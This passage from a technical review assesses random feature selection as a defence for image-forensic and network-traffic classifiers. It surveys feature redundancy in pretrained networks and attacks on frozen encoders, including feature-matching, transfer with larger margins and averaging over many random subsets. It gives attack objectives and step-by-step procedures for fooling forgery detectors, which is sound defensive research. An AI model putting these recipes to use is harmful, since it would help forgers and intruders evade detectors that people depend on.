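Two studies from 2025 extend the method to poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tests it in federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. One of ten clients altered the most influential feature in its data, and the paper reports that training the server's model on 50 or 400 random features greatly reduced the effect.

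Nowroozi, Mohammadreza and colleagues (2025) again use UNSW-NB15 and the same eight attacks in *A random deep feature selection approach to mitigate transferable adversarial attacks*. They report an effectiveness of over 60% against these attacks and over 80% against label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples.

It is unclear why random selection would help against label flipping, since a wrong label stays wrong whichever features the defender keeps. If the CNN was trained on flipped labels but the SVM on correct ones, retraining the head could explain the improvement by itself. Training an SVM on all the features with the same labels would show whether random selection contributes anything.

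The abstract also mentions attackers with "perfect" knowledge, but does not specify how they use it. In the federated study, an attacker with perfect knowledge knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, but the attack consists of changing one client's data. In the 2022 study, the attacks did not use the supposed knowledge of the feature positions. The 60% figure would be evidence that the new classifier is hard to fool only if the attacks targeted the frozen network and the SVM together. If they targeted the original CNN, as in 2022, the figure is another measurement of transfer.

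## How many random features large pretrained networks need to stay accurate

The forensic and traffic detectors only had to tell two classes apart, and a few dozen random features were often enough. A general image network may have to distinguish a thousand classes. Several studies have trained classifiers on random subsets of such a network's features, mostly to understand the network or to save computation. These studies measured clean accuracy and did not test attacks.

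### Random subsets of neurons

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) freeze a pretrained network and pick random neurons from its penultimate layer, whose outputs are the features that the last layer receives. They train a linear classifier on the chosen neurons' outputs for a new task and compare it with one trained on the whole layer. The defence with a linear head follows the same procedure but adds a secret key.

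One of the networks tested is ResNet50, a widely used CNN with 2,048 neurons in this layer, pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a classifier using a random 20% of the neurons (about 410) came within 5% of the accuracy of one using them all.

Nanda and colleagues use the term "diffused redundancy" to mean that any random subset of a layer's neurons above a certain size resembles the full layer and performs about as well on many tasks. They measure it as the share of neurons one can drop at random while keeping, for example, 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

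The effect appeared in both CNNs and transformers. The networks compared included a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The minimum number of neurons needed often depended on the new task, while the degree of redundancy depended largely on the pretraining data and loss. A defender therefore cannot choose K from the architecture alone, because two networks with the same layers can differ in how many features can be removed without much loss of accuracy.

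Nanda and colleagues also warn that dropping neurons can reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. A defender who checks only the average accuracy could miss a class that the new head rarely classifies correctly.

### A thousand classes

In *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) report exact figures for ImageNet itself. They wanted to train networks whose first K features are useful without the rest, and their baseline was linear classifiers on random features of an ordinary ResNet50. The table compares this baseline with ResNet50 networks trained from the start with only K features in the penultimate layer.

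| Features (K) | Share of 2,048 | Accuracy, random subset | Accuracy, network trained with K features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 11.3% | 72.9% |
| 32 | 1.6% | 27.2% | 74.6% |
| 64 | 3.1% | 49.5% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 6.3% | 65.7% | 75.3% |
| 256 | 12.5% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 512 | 25% | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Dropping half of the features lowers accuracy by less than one point, and dropping 87.5% lowers it by 4.4 points. With fewer features than that, accuracy falls sharply, by 16 points from 128 features to 64 and by another 22 from 64 to 32. By the 90% criterion, a defender could drop 87.5% of the features but not 94%.

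The resizing detector on BayarNet2016 was 97% accurate with 30 features. A linear head for ImageNet with about as many random features classifies only one image in four correctly, so the small subsets from the forensic experiments won't work here. A nonlinear head might do somewhat better, since Chen and colleagues' SVMs needed a curved boundary to work with few handcrafted features. But Kusupati and colleagues tried one nonlinear classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, and it did very poorly with few of the ordinary network's features.

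The last column shows that eight numbers can hold enough information for 65% accuracy if the network is trained to put it there. An ordinary network isn't trained to do this, and eight of its neurons contain only a small part of what the layer represents. Training the network for a particular small subset would solve this, but the subset would then be part of the network's design, and an attacker with a copy of the network could probably identify it.

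Choosing the best features creates a similar difficulty. In *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (2023), about 1% of a pretrained network's features, selected for their usefulness, matched the accuracy of the full set on tasks with five classes of aircraft and one training image per class. But an attacker with similar training data could repeat the selection, so the defender would lose the secrecy of a random draw.

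### Two classes and a hundred classes with the same K

A calculation with Gaussian features illustrates why the number of classes matters. Suppose the defender keeps 100 features, each with independent noise of variance 1, and all class means are the same distance δ apart. The head assigns each image to the nearest mean. With C equally common classes, its accuracy is

∫ φ(t − δ/√2) · Φ(t)^(C−1) dt,

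where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution Φ. Here t is the score of the correct class, and Φ(t)^(C−1) is the probability that every other class scores lower.

If δ is 4.65, the head confuses any given pair of classes 1% of the time. Its accuracy is then 99% with two classes, 94% with ten and 77% with a hundred. The features are equally good in all three cases, but with more classes, there are more wrong ones that could score higher than the correct one.

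If the defender keeps 200 such features instead, δ² doubles. Accuracy rises to 97.5% with a hundred classes, but only from 99% to 99.95% with two. Dropping half of the 200 features therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points with a hundred classes and by less than one point with two.

Real classes are not equally far apart, so a head that separates similar dog breeds may need more features than one that separates a larger number of very different objects.

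### Why accuracy falls slowly and then quickly

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, offer an explanation for the shape of the curve. In wide networks, they kept K random neurons of the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, using 500 random subsets for each value of K. They did not retrain the head, whereas the defence does.

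Above a critical size, the error approached that of a large ensemble of networks. The remaining gap shrank in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of neurons, the same rate at which the average of K independent measurements becomes more precise. Removing three quarters of the neurons therefore doubles the gap, which is hardly noticeable if the gap is small. Below the critical size, the error grew much faster as the number of neurons fell.

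The critical size was about 50 of the layer's 512 neurons for deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, 100 of 512 for CIFAR10, and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes. The critical size was larger for tasks with more classes, but the networks and images also differed, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

Doimo and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full layer from the subset with a linear map, to find out what the discarded neurons contained. Above the critical size, the reconstruction was almost perfect, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Such a subset contains the same information as the whole layer, apart from a little independent noise. Below the critical size, the errors were large and correlated because the discarded neurons had encoded features of the data that the remaining neurons did not.

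Once a layer is wide enough to represent everything the network has learned, further neurons mostly repeat it. The critical number of neurons then stays about the same as the layer grows, so the critical share falls. This repetition appeared only in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and only once the networks made no errors on the training data.

The forensic CNNs' flatten layers also contain each filter's responses at many positions, while ResNet50 averages each filter's responses over the image into one number. A share of features that is large enough for one kind of layer may therefore be too small for the other.

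### Correlated features and effective dimension

Correlated features are easier to drop because the rest can partly replace them. The effective dimension describes how much correlation there is in the layer as a whole. One common measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components, the uncorrelated directions into which one can decompose the features. If m directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is m.

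The number of principal components needed to capture most of the variance in a network's features varies widely. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) measures how many components account for 90% of the variance in 768 features on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of images. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, needs 505, while MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, needs only 92. *RePack then Refine* (2025) reports that for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the curve of explained variance flattens after about 32 components. The two papers' results are not directly comparable because the second doesn't use a 90% threshold.

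Variance is also an unreliable guide to what a classifier needs. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) reduced the 384 features of a small DINOv2 model to 199 principal components, and accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 78.25% to 79.83%. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* fine-tuned a larger DINOv2 model to reconstruct images better. The number of components needed for 90% of the variance fell from 671 to 124, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.5% to 63.9%.

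How well a random subset works also depends on how information is spread across individual neurons, which the effective dimension does not measure. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, randomly splits the features into two halves, computes the distances between all pairs of images in each half, and correlates the two rankings of those distances. In one test, he rotated the features onto their principal components. This preserved all distances in the full space, but the correlation between halves fell from 0.90 to nearly zero. A defender who converts the features to principal components before drawing a subset may therefore lose the redundancy that lets a random subset stay accurate.

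### Random halves of vision transformers and text embeddings

Raju also trained linear classifiers on random halves of the features of 170 vision models, many of them vision transformers, with 100 halves for each model on each of six datasets. For the DINOv2 family, the standard deviation of accuracy between halves was 0.19 percentage points on CIFAR10, 0.34 on CIFAR100 and 0.75 on a dataset of textures. A defender who keeps half of these features would thus get about the same clean accuracy with almost any key. Accuracy would probably vary more between keys that keep only 30 features.

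Text embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents a passage, give similar results. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed random features from the embeddings of six text encoders and tested the shortened embeddings on 12 classification and 14 retrieval tasks. The table shows performance with half of the features, as a percentage of the original. The results for random removal are averages over ten draws.

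| Encoder | Classification, random half | Classification, principal components | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 96.6 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Contriever | 95.4 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| E5-large | 97.7 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 90.6 |
| E5-Mistral | 98.2 | 100.4 | 99.6 | 100.6 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 97.4 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| Sentence-T5 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 95.9 | 100.2 |

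Principal components are better than random features for classification with every encoder, but only by two to three points. Retrieval results vary more. Contriever loses 12.7% with a random half of its features, although the paper's general result is a loss of "less than 10%".

Takeshita and colleagues doubt that correlated features explain these small losses. As they trained two encoders further, the correlations between features weakened, but removing half of the features did no more damage than before. They found that many features lower performance. When they removed E5-large's 1,024 features one at a time, 430 of the removals improved its average classification score, so removing features at random discards harmful ones along with useful ones. However, each of these removals changes the score only in the fourth decimal place, and some of the 430 features may look harmful by chance.

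Smaller subsets reduce performance more here too. When Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first 128 features of E5-large, an eighth of the total, classification performance fell by about 13 points.

Takeshita and colleagues also removed half of the last hidden layer of two language models that generate text, without retraining them. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 85% of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76% to about 1%. This is probably because the model has to choose each word fragment of a solution from many thousands, and one wrong choice can spoil the answer, while in a multiple-choice test it only has to rank a few options correctly.

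### Redundancy and shared vulnerability

The defence depends on redundancy, since a head trained on few features can be accurate only if those features contain most of the information in the others. But features that contain the same information may also respond to the same changes in the image. One perturbation could then alter most subsets at once, and the secret key would offer little protection.

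For example, suppose each of 300 features equals a common signal plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The signal is 1 for edited images and −1 for untouched ones. The head averages the features it receives and classifies each image by the sign of the average. With 30 random features, it misclassifies 0.3% of images.

An attacker can fool the full head by editing the image so that the common signal falls from 1 to −1. This lowers every feature by 2, and a head with 30 random features is fooled 99.7% of the time. The attacker could instead lower just ten features by 60 each. The full average again falls by 2, but 34% of all subsets of size 30 contain none of those ten features and are unaffected. Random selection therefore helps only against the second attack.

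The second attack is deliberately extreme, and real perturbations probably lie between the two. Where they lie depends on whether a small change to the pixels can alter the information that the features share, or only details that differ between features. Clean accuracy does not show which is the case, because the head with 30 features is equally accurate whichever attack the frozen network allows.

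Nanda and colleagues found that large random subsets of a layer's features resemble the full layer when measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of features arrange the same images. This is only indirect evidence that the subsets share weaknesses, because CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance. When Raju removed only the strongest principal component from a set of artificial features, their CKA with the original features fell from 1 to 0.27. Attacks often exploit directions in which ordinary images vary little, and two subsets could differ in those directions despite a high CKA.

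Subsets can also be equally accurate even if they arrange the images differently. On CIFAR10, the distances between images in two random halves of DINOv2's features had a rank correlation of only 0.37, the lowest of 36 model families, but DINOv2 was among the families whose accuracy varied least between halves. Its halves may respond differently to an attack, or they may share the few directions that separate the classes and both fail under the same attack.

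Raju came closest to testing robustness when he examined images with heavy noise, blur and other common damage. On CIFAR100, there was no clear relationship between robustness and how closely a model's halves agreed. On CIFAR10, models whose halves agreed more closely tended to lose slightly more accuracy. Random damage is not aimed at any classifier, so these results don't show whether an attacker could find one perturbation that fools most subsets. Testing that would require crafting perturbations against the frozen network and trying them on many heads that use different features.

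## Attacks aimed at the frozen network instead of the head

An attacker with a copy of the frozen network may not need to know the secret subset. The head's only input is a subset of the network's features, and an attack that changes the whole feature vector will also change most subsets of it. Several research groups have built such attacks on pretrained networks and tested them on heads that the attack did not use. None of the studies cited here ran one against heads trained on secret random subsets of deep features, so the evidence about RDFS is indirect.

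### How a subset changes with the whole vector

Let E(x) be the N features that the frozen network computes for an image x, and let δ be a change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The attacker can push the features away from their starting point,

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ over δ,

or pull them towards the features of a target image t from another class,

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖ over δ.

Neither objective contains the head or the key.

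Suppose the attacker reduces the distance to the target's features to η. With S as the matrix that selects the K secret features,

‖S E(x + δ) − S E(t)‖ ≤ ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖ = η

for every subset, because dropping entries cannot make a vector longer. If η is zero, every head gives the attacked image the same label as the target image, whatever its key. If η is larger, a head still does so as long as the target's selected features lie more than η from its decision boundary.

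A random subset of K of the N features contains on average K/N of the squared distance, so with 30 of 1,728 features the typical distance is about 13% of η. The distance to the boundary can shrink too, so this does not necessarily help the attacker. In the Gaussian model with independent, equally informative features, both distances shrink by the same factor, √(K/N).

Pushing the features away from their starting point is less reliable. A change to only a few features misses many subsets, although if the attack changes 500 of the 1,728, only about one in 31,000 subsets of size 30 contains none of the changed features. Even a large change may not alter the label. When there are many classes, moving the features far from their starting point will often put them in another class, but when there are only two, it may move them deeper into their own. The features of an edited picture, for example,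 may become even more typical of edited pictures.

A forger therefore has good reason to choose a target image, and the picture before editing is an obvious choice. The forger could look for a faint change that gives a filtered photograph nearly the same features as the original. The patches in Barni and colleagues' experiment have 4,096 pixels and only 1,728 or 3,200 features, so the forger has more numbers to adjust than to match, although a small enough change may not exist.

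### Attacks without the head

In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) tested two attacks on CIFAR10 in which the attacker knows a classifier's feature extractor but not its head, and cannot see the classifier's outputs.

The attacker in the first test has labelled images from the same task. They average the features of each class c to get a centre μ_c, and use the distances d_c = ‖E(x + δ) − μ_c‖ in place of a head's scores. For an image of class y, the attack minimises

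−log( exp(d_y) / Σ_c exp(d_c) ).

This moves the features away from the centre of the correct class and towards the others. (The formula in the paper says to maximise this loss, which would do the opposite, but the text describes minimising it.)

Abdelkader and colleagues computed the attack on one ResNet18, a small CNN, and tested it on others they had trained from different random starts. For comparison, they ran PGD through the first network's head. The table shows the accuracy of the tested networks.

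| Largest pixel change | Attack on the features | PGD through the head |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| 2/255 | 66.9% | 67.4% |
| 4/255 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 10.6% | 11.0% |

The attack works about equally well with and without a head. At 8/255, accuracy is at chance level for ten classes. The tested networks had their own convolutional layers, but an attacker facing RDFS has the same layers the defender uses, which should make the attack easier.

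In the second test, the attacker knows nothing about the new task, not even how many classes it has. The victim is a network pretrained on ImageNet, with frozen convolutional layers and a new last layer for CIFAR10. The attacker runs PGD through the original ImageNet head, targeting one of the classes that head ranks highly for the image. The victim's error rose from 22.1% to 66.2% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

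Random noise of the same size raised the error to 44.4%, so about half of the damage did not require an attack. Abdelkader and colleagues call the victim a ResNet50 in one place and a ResNet18 in another, so it is unclear whether the attacker had the same extractor. Since this attack goes through the original head, it resembles Barni and colleagues' attacks more than an attack on the features alone.

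### Attacks on public encoders

Many developers now download a large pretrained network, often called an encoder, and train only a small head for their own task. The attacker can download the same encoder. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attack such encoders by turning the feature vector away from its original direction. They subtract the average feature vector μ from both vectors and use PGD to minimise the cosine of the angle between them,

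cos( E(x + δ) − μ, E(x) − μ ).

Two heads were trained on a frozen DINOv2 transformer, one to classify images and one to segment them by labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to. Each attack had a PSNR of 40 dB. The table shows the accuracy of the classification head.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
| Through the classification head | 0.0% |
| Through the segmentation head | 40.6% |
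| On the features that describe the whole image | 7.9% |
| On the features that describe its separate patches | 0.1% |

An attack made for one head was only partly effective against another head on the same frozen network, while attacks on the features did almost as much damage as an attack made for that head. Barni and colleagues tested only attacks made through the original head, which RDFS replaces. If their networks behave like DINOv2, the published results overestimate how well RDFS would resist an attacker who targets the features instead. However, the two DINOv2 heads perform different tasks, while an RDFS head performs the same task as the head it replaces.

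Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, pull the features towards those of a target image. They train a second network to produce a separate perturbation for each picture, with the loss

2‖E(x′) − E(t)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖,

where x′ is the attacked picture. The first term matches the features, and the second keeps the change small. They tested ten encoders with the ResNet18 architecture, each pretrained on CIFAR10 with a different method, and trained heads for CIFAR10 and two other sets of photographs. The attacker's own pictures could come from any of the three.

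An attack counted as successful only if the head gave the picture the target image's label. Averaged over the ten encoders, the success rate ranged from 61% to 100%, depending on the attacker's pictures and the head's task, and was above 88% in eight of the nine combinations. The lowest rate for a single encoder was 21%. The attack worked most of the time with ten different target images, so the attacker does not need a special one.

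This is the closest published test of the inequality above. The heads used all of the encoder's features, but an attack that makes the full feature vector nearly equal to the target's does the same to every subset. The success rates do not measure how close the vectors were. A head that uses every feature might give the target's label while some features still differ a lot from the target's, and a small subset could contain many of those features.

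### Changing the frozen network

A defender could also change the convolutional layers, which RDFS leaves unchanged. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet and tested them with attacks made on the public versions. Fine-tuning all of DINOv2's weights raised its accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 92.4%. LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, raised it to just 10.4%.

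Lei and colleagues, by contrast, found that their attack still reached its target in 71% to 100% of cases after fine-tuning. They explain that a well-trained encoder's weights hardly change during fine-tuning. They used a much smaller dataset than ImageNet, so their encoders may have changed less than those of Pulfer and colleagues.

Transfer between separately trained encoders is even less predictable. In Lei and colleagues' tests, it ranged from 4% to almost 100% between encoders with the same architecture. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks rarely transferred between large encoders and saw no clear pattern in when they did. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on the image encoders of two large vision-language models seldom fooled other models. The different encoders' features formed separate clusters, so a change designed for one encoder may have little effect on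 another. A defender might therefore gain more from hiding or retraining the convolutional layers than from hiding which features the head uses.

An attacker who doesn't have the defender's frozen network can still benefit from attacking features. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers on a network's middle layers to recognise the features of each ImageNet class. Their attack changes a picture so that its features resemble those of a chosen class and move away from their original values. When transferred from one CNN architecture to another, it produced the chosen class in 16 to 31% of cases, compared with 1 to 3% for a strong attack through the output layer. The rate was 7 to 18% without the term that moves the features away from their original values. The most transferable attacks came from middle layers,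 so attacking the last features before the head may not be the best choice when the networks differ.

### Going further past the old boundary

An attacker can also keep the original head and simply continue the attack after it succeeds. Li and colleagues implement this by changing the condition for stopping. Let z_wrong and z_right be the original network's scores for the wrong and the right class. The attack stops only when

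z_wrong − z_right > c.

The usual attacks stop at a margin of c = 0. A larger margin forces the features to move further, because the old head computes its scores from them. This helps the attack fool the new head if the original step was too short, but not necessarily if it was in the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues used the two architectures from the RDFS experiment and VGG-16, a CNN designed for object recognition. The detectors had to recognise median filtering, resizing or added noise in patches of 128 × 128 pixels. The table shows how often PGD fooled a second network, with the average PSNR in brackets.

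| Attacked network → tested network | Task | c = 0 | Largest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → BayarNet2016 | Median filtering | 5.4% (67.5 dB) | 94.6% (45.4 dB) |
| BayarNet2016 → BarniNet2018 | Median filtering | 0.2% (74.5 dB) | 83.6% (43.5 dB) |
| VGG-16 → BayarNet2016 | Resizing | 1.8% (75.4 dB) | 52.0% (28.9 dB) |
| BayarNet2016 → BarniNet2018 | Resizing | 0.4% (66.9 dB) | 82.8% (31.6 dB) |
| VGG-16 → BayarNet2016 | Added noise | 5.8% (60.6 dB) | 82.8% (46.8 dB) |

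Attacks on detectors of median filtering and added noise had almost never transferred, but now they usually did, with changes of less than two grey levels per pixel. Resizing detectors were harder to fool. Attacks from VGG-16 transferred only half the time, even with changes of about nine grey levels, which would probably be visible. From BarniNet2018 to BayarNet2016, the success rate never rose much above 20%, because the gradient almost vanished and a larger margin didn't help.

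A larger margin can also reduce transfer. When Li and colleagues attacked BayarNet2016's resizing detector with the Carlini and Wagner method, transfer to BarniNet2018 fell from 85% to 80% as c rose from 80 to 100. They suggest that some images moved far enough to cross the second network's boundary twice, which put them back on the correct side.

The networks in this study shared no layers, whereas an RDFS head receives features from the same layers that the attacker has studied. The stronger attacks would therefore probably transfer to RDFS heads at least as well. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they list random feature selection among the defences they want to examine in future.

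*Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks* applies the same idea to network traffic, using two CNN architectures and two datasets. Each attack again keeps changing the input after it crosses the first network's decision boundary. Nearly all the attacks fooled the second network in 41 to 100% of cases, but one did so in only 2%. This study did not test random feature subsets either.

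Its results are weaker evidence than those of Li and colleagues. The tables contain no attacks that stop at the boundary, so they do not show how much the extra strength contributed. The published algorithm also checks the second network's answer while it creates the adversarial example, which an attacker who relies on transfer could not do. Some results also look like copying errors. For example, the FGSM figures for transfer between the first and second datasets are identical in both directions.

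### Changing the features as well as the classifier

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* tests replacing the neural network's features as well as its head. The new features are handcrafted histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which count how often edges of each direction occur in each part of a picture. The attacks came from VGG16, trained on CIFAR10, and the classifiers were two SVMs, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network.

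Under FGSM with pixel changes of up to 4/255, these classifiers lost 17 to 59% of their original accuracy, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. AlexNet, an ordinary CNN, lost only 14%.

The paper's conclusion that such features provide no defence is therefore true when they are compared with AlexNet, but not with the network the attacker used. The table shows the accuracy of VGG16, AlexNet and the kernel SVM with the best HOG settings.

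| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (attacked directly) | 98% | about 18% | about 1% |
| AlexNet | 90% | about 77% | about 83% |
| Kernel SVM on HOG features | 86% | 60% | 73% |

Changing the features and the classifier stopped most of the attacks, as retraining or replacing the head did in many of the RDFS tests. However, changing both worked no better than switching to another neural network.

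FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 40 combinations of HOG classifier and settings, although PGD was much stronger against VGG16. The paper suggests that PGD's repeated steps exploit details of VGG16 that HOG features do not contain, while FGSM's single large step disturbs the edges in the image. A defence that withstands PGD computed on the original network may still fail against a cruder attack.

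The size of the losses is uncertain because the study measured accuracy on the images the classifiers were trained on. With one HOG setting, the kernel SVM was 74% accurate on these images but 33% accurate in cross-validation, on images it had not seen. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, each unchanged training image is its own nearest neighbour. Any change to the image removes this advantage, so part of the loss might have occurred with random noise too.

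### Robustness inherited from the frozen network

The inequality for subsets also helps the defender. If no allowed change to a picture can move the full feature vector by more than η, none can move any subset of it by more than η. A head's prediction therefore stays the same if its decision boundary is more than η away from the original picture's features, even if the attacker knows the key.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested whether heads inherit robustness. They started with adversarially trained networks, whose training images included adversarial examples made against the network as it learned. They froze all layers but the last, trained a new last layer on ordinary images from another task, and attacked the complete classifier directly with PGD. The pixel limit was 8/255 for the CIFAR100 networks and 5/255 for the ImageNet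 networks.

| Frozen network | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, ordinary training | CIFAR10 | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR100, adversarial training | CIFAR10 | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | CIFAR10 | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | CIFAR10 | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | CIFAR100 | 72.8% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | CIFAR100 | 68.9% | 15.2% |

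The heads never saw an adversarial example during training, so any robustness they had came from the frozen layers. The robust ImageNet network was about 27% accurate under attack on its own task, and its CIFAR10 head kept most of that accuracy. But adversarial training of a whole network on CIFAR10 gave 53.1%, so relying on robust frozen layers is less effective than adversarial training on the target task.

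In another test, Shafahi and colleagues reset the last layers of robust networks and retrained them on the same task. Robustness did not fall when they retrained only the final layers, but it dropped suddenly once they retrained more of the network. This suggests that robustness lies largely in the feature extractor. RDFS usually starts from an ordinary network, and in these experiments, new heads on ordinary networks had almost no robustness. Those heads used all the features, though, so the experiments do not show what happens with a small random subset.

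More complicated heads did not help either. A head with five hidden layers on an ordinary ImageNet network raised CIFAR100 accuracy under PGD from zero to 6.6%, but it had fitted its training data so perfectly that the gradients PGD needs had almost disappeared. When Shafahi and colleagues switched to the Carlini and Wagner loss, which avoids this problem, accuracy fell back to zero. An RDFS test with deep, fully connected heads could produce the same false gain.

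Fine-tuning a robust network can destroy its robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all layers of the robust CIFAR100 network for CIFAR10 with almost no restriction, clean accuracy rose to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.6%. With a penalty that kept the features close to their old values, clean accuracy was 79.4% and accuracy under attack was 17.6%. Retraining all the layers may therefore stop attacks made on the public version, as Pulfer and colleagues found, but still leave the network vulnerable to attacks made directly on it.

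*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) strengthens a public encoder against attackers who have access to it but not to the final classifier. It aims to tune the encoder once so that it stays robust across many tasks without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

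## Attacks on the average over many random subsets

An attacker who knows how the defence works, but not which features the defender kept, can train substitute heads on random subsets and look for one change to the image that fools most of them. If the substitutes resemble the defender's head, the change will probably fool that head too. A cautious defender has to expect this attack, because under Kerckhoffs's principle one should always assume that the attacker knows the system. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* cites this principle against defences that rely on obscurity.

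Chen and colleagues tried an attack on the average over many random subsets against their SVMs, which used handcrafted features. For CNN features, the evidence comes from attacks on other randomised defences.

### Expectation over transformation

The attack is a case of expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use it against classifiers f that first apply a random transformation t to their input. A single draw of t gives an unreliable gradient, so they attack the average output over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

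∇ₓ 𝔼ₜ[f(t(x))] = 𝔼ₜ[∇ₓ f(t(x))],

and the attacker can estimate the right-hand side from a few random draws at each step.

With RDFS, the random part is the feature subset together with the head trained on it. The attack has four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of K features and train a head on each.
2. Compute the gradient of each head's loss with respect to the image, and average the M gradients.
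3. Change the image in the direction of the average, as in PGD, and repeat.
4. Test the result on further heads that the attack did not use, and continue until it fools enough of them.

The share of heads fooled in the last step estimates the chance of fooling the defender's head. The estimate is good only if the attacker's training data, type of head and K are close to the defender's.

The attack is cheap because all heads use the same frozen network. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the i-th head's loss with respect to its K inputs, and let Sᵢᵀ put these K numbers back in their places among the N features. With J as the matrix that records how each feature responds to each pixel, the average gradient is

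Jᵀ · (1/M) Σᵢ Sᵢᵀgᵢ.

The attacker adds up the heads' gradients at the flatten layer and then needs only one backward pass through the CNN, regardless of the number of heads.

In the three-feature example from the Gaussian model, the attack on the full detector failed against the detector that uses only the first two features, because it raised the first feature by more than it lowered the second. Averaging the weights of all three possible two-feature detectors, with a missing feature counted as zero, gives −0.22, 0.67 and 1.78. An attack on this average raises the first feature by only a third as much as it lowers the second. At α = 2, this attack succeeds against the detector that uses the first two features 18% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the attack on the full detector, but its change to the features is about a third longer. The average is therefore a better target than the full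 detector, but moving along the line between the class means is better still, succeeding 92% of the time with a somewhat longer change.

### Averaging 50 or 100 SVMs

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows k, the number of features kept. They trained 50 or 100 SVMs on random subsets of that size, averaged their outputs and ran their feature attack on the average. They then tested the attacked feature vectors on random-subset detectors for histogram equalization and 3 × 3 median filtering.

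The attack worked better with 100 SVMs than with 50. It was about as effective as the attack on the full detector for equalization, and always less effective for median filtering. Chen and colleagues conclude that random selection improves security even against more elaborate attacks.

The result shows that averaging a few dozen SVMs is not enough to defeat the defence, but 100 SVMs may be too few to represent all subsets. With k = 20, a given feature has a 23% chance of being in none of 50 random subsets, and a 5% chance of being in none of 100. The gradient for such a feature is zero, so the attack leaves it unchanged, although the defender may be using it. With k = 5, nearly half of the 686 features are in none of 100 subsets. Having fewer missing features probably explains part of the attack's improvement from 50 to 100 SVMs, and an attacker could train many more than 100.

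Athalye and colleagues describe a similar problem with a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers attacked a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the smaller attack overfitted to those patterns. When they applied EOT to the whole distribution of patterns, accuracy fell to zero.

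The stopping rule also favours the defender. At ε = 0.5, the attack stops when the average output reaches the decision boundary, even though many of the attacker's own SVMs may still give the right answer. A more careful attacker would continue until nearly all of them fail. Chen and colleagues compare the two attacks at equal ε but do not report how much the averaged attack changed the features, so it is unclear which attack is more effective for a given amount of change.

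They used only raw features. Averaging should help most with normalised features, where it corrects the angle mismatch that weakens the attack on the full detector. The test therefore omits the setting that Chen and colleagues recommend to defenders, where a better attack could weaken the defence most.

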